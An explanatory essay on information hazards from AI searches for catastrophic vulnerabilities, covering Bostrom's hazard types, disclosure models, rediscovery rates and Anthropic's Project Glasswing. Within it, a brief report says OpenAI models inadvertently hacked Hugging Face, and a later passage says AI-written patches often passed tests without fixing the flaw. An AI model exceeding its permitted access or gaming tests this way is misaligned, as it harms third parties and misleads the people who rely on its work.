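# Information hazards of using AI to search for catastrophic vulnerabilities

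## Information hazards and the search for catastrophic weaknesses

An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information. People who look for dangerous weaknesses in order to fix them routinely create such hazards, because an accurate description of a weakness helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. AI systems can now do much of the searching, quickly and on a large scale, which makes this old security problem considerably bigger.

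On December 5, 2026, the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws have always been in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. Both companies expect their own move to continue into the first half of 2027. They told the US government before the public, did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, and restricted access to the findings. This withholds useful information from attackers, but also from engineers at hospitals and banks who would want to know which algorithm to replace first.

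This kind of testing is at least partly a defensive search, a systematic effort to find weaknesses in order to fix them. The hardest questions come from searches for catastrophic vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in technology, biology or institutions that could let a small effort cause very large harm. Each weakness discovered is called a finding, and the findings together form a vulnerability map. The map may be stored in a report, a database, an AI agent's logs, or the weights (numbers) that make up a trained AI model.

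A repair is any measure that makes a weakness unusable, such as a software patch, a new standard or a vaccine. A leak occurs whenever a finding passes from the searcher to someone who would misuse it, whether through theft, publication or a correct guess based on the searcher's behavior.

### How true information does harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from a philosophy paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that because the definition refers to risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way for harm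 to follow, since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology and be too broad to be useful.

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as weapon blueprints or pathogen sequences. The combination to a safe is also a data hazard, because anyone who has it can open the safe without special skill. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. The first atomic explosion showed physicists that such a bomb was possible, which was useful knowledge for anyone deciding whether to spend years building one. In these terms, the cryptography announcement withheld the data but released the idea that the weaknesses exist and that current AI can find them.

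An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing to a danger, whether its details are already public or remain hidden. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for an effective one, so any pointer saves work. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Nielsen (2023) suggests another example in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies.

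Template hazards arise from examples that others can imitate. For instance, the way a firm organizes itself may give it an edge, and a competitor can copy that arrangement without stealing any documents. In a defensive search, the template is the procedure, which covers which model to use, what instructions to give it, and how to check the results. Someone who learns the procedure can reproduce the findings, which is a good reason to guard methods as closely as results.

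Signaling hazards come from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. In Bostrom's example, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and society then loses research that it needed. Similarly, when a government suddenly urges everyone to abandon a type of cryptography, outsiders can infer that it knows something. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings rattled markets in the week of the cryptography announcement, although nobody had published any technical details.

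Bostrom's paper also has a category for information that strengthens an enemy, and its main example is military research. A country develops a weapon, its rivals copy it, and the country faces that weapon in the next war. Bostrom doubts that a technological leader can stay a few steps ahead forever. Secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and if nobody can keep a secret for more than about one generation of weapons, faster research only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. A laboratory with a far better search tool than anyone else faces much the same worry. It also faces what Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard, in which possessing information makes the holder a target.

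His most important remark for this subject, made almost in passing, is that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an adversary as the defenders get better at focusing on their greatest weaknesses. A complete vulnerability map would be the extreme case. He still hopes that investigating a risk usually reduces it, but he doesn't argue for this.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The reason to search anyway is that the weakness may exist whether or not a defender looks for it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been various shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people cannot put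 a ball back.

His thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but in the thought experiment some glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough.

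The imaginary Szilard realizes that he must keep his discovery secret but has no way to do so. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the ban is for, and some will guess correctly. Spies and careless employees spread the secret further, and scientists abroad discover the same weakness independently, which is called rediscovery. Any defender who needs other people's cooperation for a repair faces some form of Szilard's dilemma, as the two AI companies did in December 2026.

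The hypothesis generalizes the story. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

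- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the few people who want a catastrophe the "apocalyptic residual", and he argues that even a small group is enough to cause one. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He guesses that halving their number might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, and if one user could kill a billion people, it hardly matters whether the group has 8,000 members or 4,000.

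He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. The remedies that would cover the most cases are far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance. He acknowledges their dangers and doesn't pass final judgment on them.

Bostrom writes very little about the hazard of looking for black balls, and mostly in the notes. He says risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and a note adds that it can also raise risk by generating information hazards. In his account, a period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy way to do harm, and ends when affordable protection arrives or the capability is lost. A defender who makes the discovery therefore starts that period, and has to hope that secrecy holds until the repair is ready.

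Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best and finds most scientific self-censorship halfhearted. The dispute over whether to publish certain avian flu studies probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. But he notes that successful suppression would leave no trace in the public record, so the known cases are likely to make secrecy look worse than it is.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* raises a serious objection to the hypothesis. Ćirković argues that the urn wrongly makes invention look random. Technologies grow out of neighboring technologies by steps that people can explain, so researchers could map possible inventions, locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. That would deal with the problem at its source, before anyone needs mass surveillance. He compares the task to car repair, where a good mechanic has a compact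 mental map of what each part does and what tends to fail, while an ignorant owner sees only a tangle of parts.

Bostrom had already partly conceded the premise, since his paper allows that the balls may have textures that hint at their color, or strings that tie some of them together. His note on risk assessment is a stronger reply, because a map of where the black balls lie is also a map of vulnerabilities, and Ćirković doesn't discuss who else might read it. Nielsen observes that dangerous new weapons usually come from searches directed by better understanding, not from chance. This supports Ćirković's objection to the urn model, but it also means that anyone who steals the map gets the understanding that directs such a search.

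It is still unclear how coarse a map can be and remain useful. The mechanic's mental map is much vaguer than the manufacturer's documentation, and a map that only marked fields where research should go slowly might help steer funding without revealing a method. It would still be an attention hazard. Ćirković's proposal is therefore viable only if someone works out how to keep the map secure as well as how to make it.

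In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, and he warns that extreme cases lead to bad policy. His objection is reasonable when applied to remedies as drastic as universal surveillance. It has less force against defensive search, because the case for defensive search depends only on there being some weaknesses that take few resources to exploit and can be repaired.

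### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also reveal secrets. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good. Each member can take some step alone, and each judges that step independently and imperfectly. If the step is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to bring it about, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

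Their model puts numbers on this. Let the true value of releasing a finding be −1 on some scale, so that release does harm. Each holder of the finding estimates that value with an honest error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A holder releases the finding if the estimate comes out above zero. For a single holder the chance of that mistake, *p*, is about 16%. For *N* holders the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

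| People who can each release the finding | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The group in the table leans toward release even though none of its members is malicious, careless or biased. The most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, because once one of the twenty publishes, the caution of the other nineteen has no effect.

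Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a security elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that whether the staff were wrong is still debatable, but one magazine's decision to publish was enough to release what four governments had withheld.

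Under the proposed "principle of conformity", each person in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer leans toward action. One way is to discuss the decision first, though with dangerous findings, sharing the information may be the act in dispute. Another is to require stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if they estimate it at above 1. People can also defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote while privately disagreeing. For five people in the model, a majority vote does almost as well as a decision-maker who knows the true value.

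One worry is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the war in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that some excess boldness helped them. A later blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, corrects this account by showing that the curse affects people who trust their first estimate, rather than groups in general. People who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

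The model also assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true of colleagues in one laboratory and even less often true of copies of one AI model. Shared errors make it less likely than the table implies that one person or copy will misjudge alone, but when the judgment is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake.

### What AI changes

Defensive searches and the hazards above are much older than AI. A shortage of specialists used to limit both, since each specialist could examine only a few systems at a time. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own across a very wide range of software, and researchers also used it to discover improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks affected no system in use, which is presumably why the company could describe them openly.

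AI also lowers the cost of a search for attackers. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, and that organizations had only months to prepare (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell both AI and security, so they have a commercial interest in the warning, but their forecast is consistent with what the models have done.

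A search that a machine performs is also easy to repeat. Szilard could reasonably hope that nobody else would have his idea for a while, whereas two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, though such weaknesses had always existed. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. When a search is easy to repeat, keeping the result secret is less valuable and searching defensively is less harmful, because someone else would soon have found the weakness anyway. Whether a given search lowers risk on balance depends on how likely the weakness is to be rediscovered or leaked and how quickly it can be repaired.

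The model that runs the search can also be copied, unlike a human expert. Photographing a cryptographer's notes doesn't give a spy the cryptographer's skill, but someone who copies a model's weights can run the search again, extend it to new targets and make as many further copies as the hardware allows. Deleting the vulnerability map doesn't prevent this. This risk explains why the two companies tightened security around their most capable models as well as around the findings, and why OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

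A hostile party is anyone who would use a finding to do harm. There are four kinds, and they differ in what they could do with a stolen map:

- A person acting alone, such as an extortionist, an embittered insider or a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Lone actors usually lack the skill to search for themselves, so a finished finding helps them most.
- A group, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organization, which can divide up the work and pay for what it lacks.
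- A state. It can afford to steal the map or the weights, and it may be able to repeat the search without stealing anything.
- An AI system. In July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A stolen copy of the searcher could serve any of the human parties or act without them, and a later, more capable system might make use of findings that an earlier one had recorded.

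## When a defensive search lowers the risk

Finding a weakness costs money and creates an information hazard, so a defensive search has to achieve something that would not have happened without it. The usual justification in software security is that it is better for a defender to find a flaw than for a criminal to. Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, tested that reasoning in his 2005 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and ended up doubting it. Later researchers disputed his results, but his way of posing the problem applies to any defensive search.

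In his account, finding a flaw can help if an attacker would have found the same one, or if the search noticeably reduces the number of flaws left for attackers to find. Both depend on how many flaws there are. If the number is enormous and people find flaws in random order, two searchers will rarely find the same one, and the defender will mostly be telling attackers about flaws they would never have noticed.

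Attackers learn of the flaw through the repair itself. A company that releases a patch usually also announces the flaw, and many owners install the patch months later or never. Rescorla wrote *C*pub for the cost of attacks after an announcement, and *C*priv for the cost of earlier, quieter attacks by someone who finds the flaw and keeps it private. A defender who discloses the flaw incurs *C*pub for certain. A defender who stays silent incurs both costs, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability *p*r. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

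*p*r × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80%.

To estimate that chance, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a public database and worked out when each had entered its program. If searching were depleting the supply of flaws, reports should have become less frequent as the flaws aged. When he looked separately at flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, he found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the data, which he thought exaggerated any decline, still gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. He found little evidence that searching helps, though he didn't claim to have proved it useless.

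He also said that the balance of benefit to risk improves if computers install patches automatically, or if a company can repair a flaw without revealing it. He exempted research into new kinds of flaw and into automatic ways of finding them, which covers much of what AI companies now do.

The best-known reply is *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter. Because the database often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, they traced 140 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD through its source code to the version where each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that by the end of the study, people had found about two-thirds of the flaws in that first version.

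So the stock of flaws can shrink, though slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually serious about security. The researchers could not tell how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. But in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became more secure with time.

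### An illustrative model

Rescorla's inequality concerns the disclosure of a flaw that someone has already found. A defender deciding whether to search at all also has to consider leaks and failed repairs. The following model is only illustrative, but it shows how these fit together. For a single weakness, let

- *p* be the chance that a hostile party finds it unaided,
- *L* be the chance that the defender's finding leaks, and
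- *r* be the chance that a repair is in place before a hostile party uses it.

Without a search nobody knows to make the repair, so the risk is simply *p*. With a search, a hostile party can discover the weakness unaided or, failing that, learn of it through a leak. The chance that one of these happens is *p* + *L*(1 − *p*). Harm follows only if the repair also fails or comes too late, which makes the risk

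(1 − *r*) × (*p* + *L*(1 − *p*))

Searching lowers the risk when this is smaller than *p*, which means that

*r* > *L*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *L*(1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is the share of the hostile party's total chance that the search created. The search lowers the risk only if the repair removes more than that share.

Suppose one finding in ten leaks, so *L* = 0.1. If a hostile party has a 30% chance of finding the weakness anyway, the search raises its chance of learning about it to 37%, so the search lowers the risk only if the chance of repair exceeds about 19%. Most software flaws should have a higher chance of repair than that. If the hostile party's own chance is only 2%, the search raises it to nearly 12%, and the chance of repair must exceed about 83%. The table gives the required chance of repair for other values.

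| Chance of unaided discovery (*p*) | *L* = 1% | *L* = 10% | *L* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 33% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% | 82% |
| 30% | 2% | 19% | 54% |
| 80% | under 1% | 2% | 11% |

Searching for obscure weaknesses is usually a poor choice because it can remove so little risk. A perfect repair of the 2% weakness removes two percentage points of risk, while a search with no repair adds almost ten. With an even chance of repair, the search roughly triples the risk, from 2% to 5.9%. Cutting the chance of a leak from 10% to 1% lowers the chance of repair needed to break even from 83% to 33%. If no repair is possible, searching raises the risk unless the finding cannot leak or a hostile party is certain to discover the weakness anyway. This makes dangerous pathogens, which nobody can patch, a much harder case than software.

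Rescorla's worry corresponds to *L* = 1, because a public announcement tells everyone. The chance of repair must then exceed 1 − *p*. If attackers would rarely have found the flaw, almost every owner would need to install the patch before the first attack.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats *p* as fixed, but an attention hazard can raise it even if no document leaks. If news of a search prompts hostile parties to look in the right place, and their chance of unaided discovery rises from 2% to 10%, the required chance of repair in the example with *L* = 0.1 rises from 83% to about 89%.

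Findings stored together can also leak together. If a defender keeps fifty findings in one database that a thief has a 10% chance of copying, nothing will probably leak, but if the thief succeeds, he gets everything and can pick whichever weakness is worst or slowest to repair. If the defender instead stores them in fifty separate places, each with an independent 10% chance of a leak, at least one will almost certainly get out. The expected number of leaked findings is five either way, so separate storage is better only when harm grows more than proportionally with the number leaked. When a single finding is enough for a catastrophe, separate storage helps only if it makes each finding considerably harder to steal.

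Whether a search lowers the risk also depends on timing. It may bring forward a danger that would otherwise have arrived decades later, perhaps after better protection existed. But it may also give defenders a head start on a repair that takes ten years.

Finally, the model assigns the same harm to every misuse. A state that discovers a weakness may hold it in reserve, but a leak might give it to someone in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, who could never have discovered it and would use it at once. If misuse after a leak does three times as much harm as misuse after unaided discovery, the required chance of repair in the 30% example rises from 19% to 41%.

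### How often people find the same weakness

*p* is probably the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because hostile parties rarely announce what they find. Researchers have instead counted how often two people independently find the same software flaw. A critic objected that bug hunters tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla (2004) conceded on a mailing list that this was an open question.

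In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders, so rediscovery is not negligible. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder had to report the flaw before Microsoft released its patch to be counted, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone who did.

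Two larger studies followed in 2017, with rather different results. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. According to CyberScoop, they estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else finds and discloses a given hoarded zero-day. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied 2,679 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had more than one independent finder. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

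Those are the corrected figures. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) summarized the original version, which put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Critics then pointed to problems in the data, and some of Chrome's "duplicates" turned out to come from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the kinds of flaw in each sample. RAND's flaws came from a private research group, and Ablon and Bogart thought they resembled what a sophisticated state might have in its arsenal. Someone assembling an arsenal has good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to the software's makers, many of which are easy to find. They also cite data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs paying people to report flaws, in which 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicate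 reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

The studies also counted different events. In slides on the RAND work, Ablon (2017) defined a collision as a flaw that someone else independently discovers *and discloses*. If a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet, that discovery would not count. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the maker, but such reports mostly stop once a patch is out, so there was often little time for one to arrive. Records are also incomplete. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

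On a personal blog, hboeck objects that nobody could know RAND's collision rate without seeing every zero-day that other parties had found. That seems right if the figure is meant as the chance that *anyone* else has the flaw. The figure is better read as the rate at which hoarded flaws become public, which is a poor guide to what rival states know. It also includes discoveries by well-meaning researchers, which the model's *p* should exclude because those researchers would help repair the flaw.

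These rates matter to governments deciding whether to keep a flaw for spying or tell the maker about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. But an annual rate can make a long-lived flaw look safer than it is. At a steady 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery reaches about 30% after six years, and the zero-days in RAND's sample lasted roughly seven years on average. So even the lower estimate could put a long-lived flaw near the 30% example above, where a defensive search needs only a modest chance of repair to lower the risk, if a fair share of those who rediscover such flaws are hostile.

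### The Linux kernel in 2026

All of these figures describe searches by people using tools from 2017 or earlier. Ozment listed people's use of similar tools first among the likely causes of rediscovery. AI has made that cause much stronger, and the clearest evidence comes from the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones.

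Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who deals with reports on the kernel's security mailing list. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week, with AI-generated junk accounting for the increase. From the beginning of 2026, the list received five to ten a day, and most were now correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, the team also saw different people report the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

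In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that a flood of reports of bugs found with AI had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, new kernel documentation noted that several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. Torvalds concluded that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. Researchers keep sending duplicates because they can't see one another's reports on the list.

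In the model, *p* is close to 1 for these bugs. If two volunteers find a bug on the same day with a commercial tool, a criminal with the same tool can presumably find it that week. Keeping the bug secret then achieves little, a leak does little extra harm, and almost any chance of repair justifies the search. Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in more or less random order looks wrong for this kind of search.

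Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for these reports, only the observation that duplicates arrive daily. According to the documentation, most of the reports were ordinary bugs that people had mistaken for security flaws. Many people find the easy bugs, and the Bugcrowd figures suggest that serious flaws attract fewer duplicates. The flood of reports also leaves less time for writing patches. Torvalds described people spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a month ago. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already closed their reward program in January because of pointless AI reports.

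According to heise's *Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds reasons that whatever one person can find with an AI tool, someone else can find too. This depends on other people having the tool. When a company searches with a model it has not released, its researchers may be the only people who can find a particular weakness. The better the model, the more of its findings will be weaknesses that nobody else would have found soon. For those findings, *p* may be low for now, which is the situation that worried Rescorla.

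*p* probably won't stay low. Competitors build similar models, as the two laboratories that separately found cryptographic weaknesses have shown, and the company may eventually release its own. A restricted model therefore keeps a finding fairly secret only while its owner's lead lasts. Suppose that *p* is 2% during the first year and will reach 80% once comparable models are widely available. A defender who looked only at the first year would want an 83% chance of repair before searching. But without a search the weakness would still be there in the second year, so the defender should use a figure close to 80%, and almost any chance of repair would then justify the search.

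Torvalds's conclusion about secrecy therefore fails for restricted models, but his conclusion about whether to search holds up better. While defenders have the lead, publishing a finding gives attackers something they could not otherwise have obtained, so a private process makes sense. Defenders also need to finish the repair before the lead runs out. This is plausible for a flaw that takes weeks to patch, but much less so for one built into equipment that owners replace every twenty years. An early warning could still help those owners start sooner.

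### When both sides search more

The model above covers one weakness at a time, but cheap AI lets attackers and defenders search for thousands. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when both sides increase their investment together, attackers tend to benefit at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In their simplest model of cyberattacks, a system contains *N* flaws, and no new ones appear. Attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. Defenders fix whatever they find, so the attackers end up with a usable zero-day only where the defenders missed the flaw. The expected number is

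*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so doubling both efforts nearly doubles the attackers' stock, which is consistent with Rescorla's pessimism. At high levels, the defenders find nearly all the flaws, so further effort by both sides shrinks that stock. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with defending a border, where half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because attackers can go around it.

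The middle column of the table applies their formula to a system with ten flaws. The right-hand column changes one assumption, so that defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
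| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this version of the model, if defenders repair every flaw they find, the attackers' stock peaks when each side has found half of the flaws, then falls to zero as both find the rest. Extra searching by both sides eventually reduces that stock only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. The defenders' long-run advantage therefore depends on repair at least as much as on discovery, and it does not extend to weaknesses that people can find but not fix.

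Garfinkel and Dafoe relax several of their assumptions and still find the same basic pattern. Defenders do better when they and attackers tend to discover the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. The duplicate reports on the Linux list fit that prediction well. If both sides ran the same tool with equal effort, attackers would find only flaws that defenders had also found, and the outcome would depend on whether defenders could patch them before attackers exploited them.

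The formula also shows why a defender might want to temporarily restrict public access to the best model. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, attackers can expect 2.5 usable ones. If defenders use a restricted model to find nine while attackers still find five, that number drops to 0.5. The formula doesn't account for leaks, though, and a leak could expose more flaws when a defender holds nine findings instead of five.

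The expected number of usable flaws tends to understate the danger of catastrophic vulnerabilities, because a single flaw may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each side finds eight of the ten flaws at random and defenders repair all of theirs, attackers hold an average of only 1.6 usable flaws, fewer than at the peak, but the chance that they hold at least one is about 98%.

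## Project Glasswing: AI search for software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't make it generally available. Its program, Project Glasswing, aimed to give defenders a temporary lead by letting selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

To find a flaw, Mythos Preview reads a program, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) says Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this. The ability emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and at working on its own.

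The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, and more than 40 other organizations got access. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and required each to meet its security standards first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

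People disagree about how large the lead was to begin with. Mosk cites a US government test of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks, in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. But Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, writes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos Preview. He adds that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Reproducing a published result is easier than getting it first, so Aisle's work doesn't prove that the cheaper models would have found the same flaws unprompted, but it suggests that a lead in finding flaws can shrink quickly once people know what to look for.

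### From discovery to installation

Several people have to handle a finding before it protects anyone. The public figures come from a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview, have found. They cover only open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 | Who has the details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model proposes a flaw | 37,966 | Anthropic |
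| An outside security firm checks it | 6,376, of which 6,009 proved valid | Anthropic and one of six firms |
| The maintainers receive a private report | 5,087, in 680 projects | The maintainers as well |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 | Anyone who studies the fix |
| Users install the fix | Unknown | Anyone who studies the fix |

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if they miss it, publication exposes an unfixed flaw. Anthropic can therefore grant 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress. It also reserves the right to change deadlines in unusual circumstances, according to the security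 company VulnCheck.

A finding can leak at any of these stages. A thief who copied the full list of candidates would have almost 38,000 leads, though many would be duplicates or mistakes. An outside firm holds fewer findings, but it has confirmed them and written down how to reproduce them, which would save a thief work. A maintainer's mailbox usually holds reports of flaws in only one project, so a break-in there would expose much less, but there are 680 projects and some probably have weak security.

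Anthropic first lists each finding in its public ledger only as a hash, a string of characters that a computer derives from the finding's text. This limits what the ledger reveals, because nobody can work backward from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one listed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company adds a severity rating once the maintainers have the report, and names the project only after the disclosure deadline has passed.

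### What a fix tells an attacker

Defenders can't release a fix without revealing information about the flaw. A fix changes the code at or near the flaw, so anyone who compares the old and new versions learns roughly where the flaw was and often what kind it was. This narrows a search through perhaps millions of lines of code to a few. Installing the fix protects people from that flaw, but the flaw is now much easier to find in any system that hasn't been updated.

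Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks temporarily become more frequent after a software maker releases a patch, and that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. AI probably shortens the time users have to install a patch. Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a status report from May, that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw, which makes any delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous.

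A partial fix adds a risk because it reveals a flaw that is still open. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often closed some routes to it and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to have a skilled engineer check AI-written patches before release.

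### Did the search help attackers?

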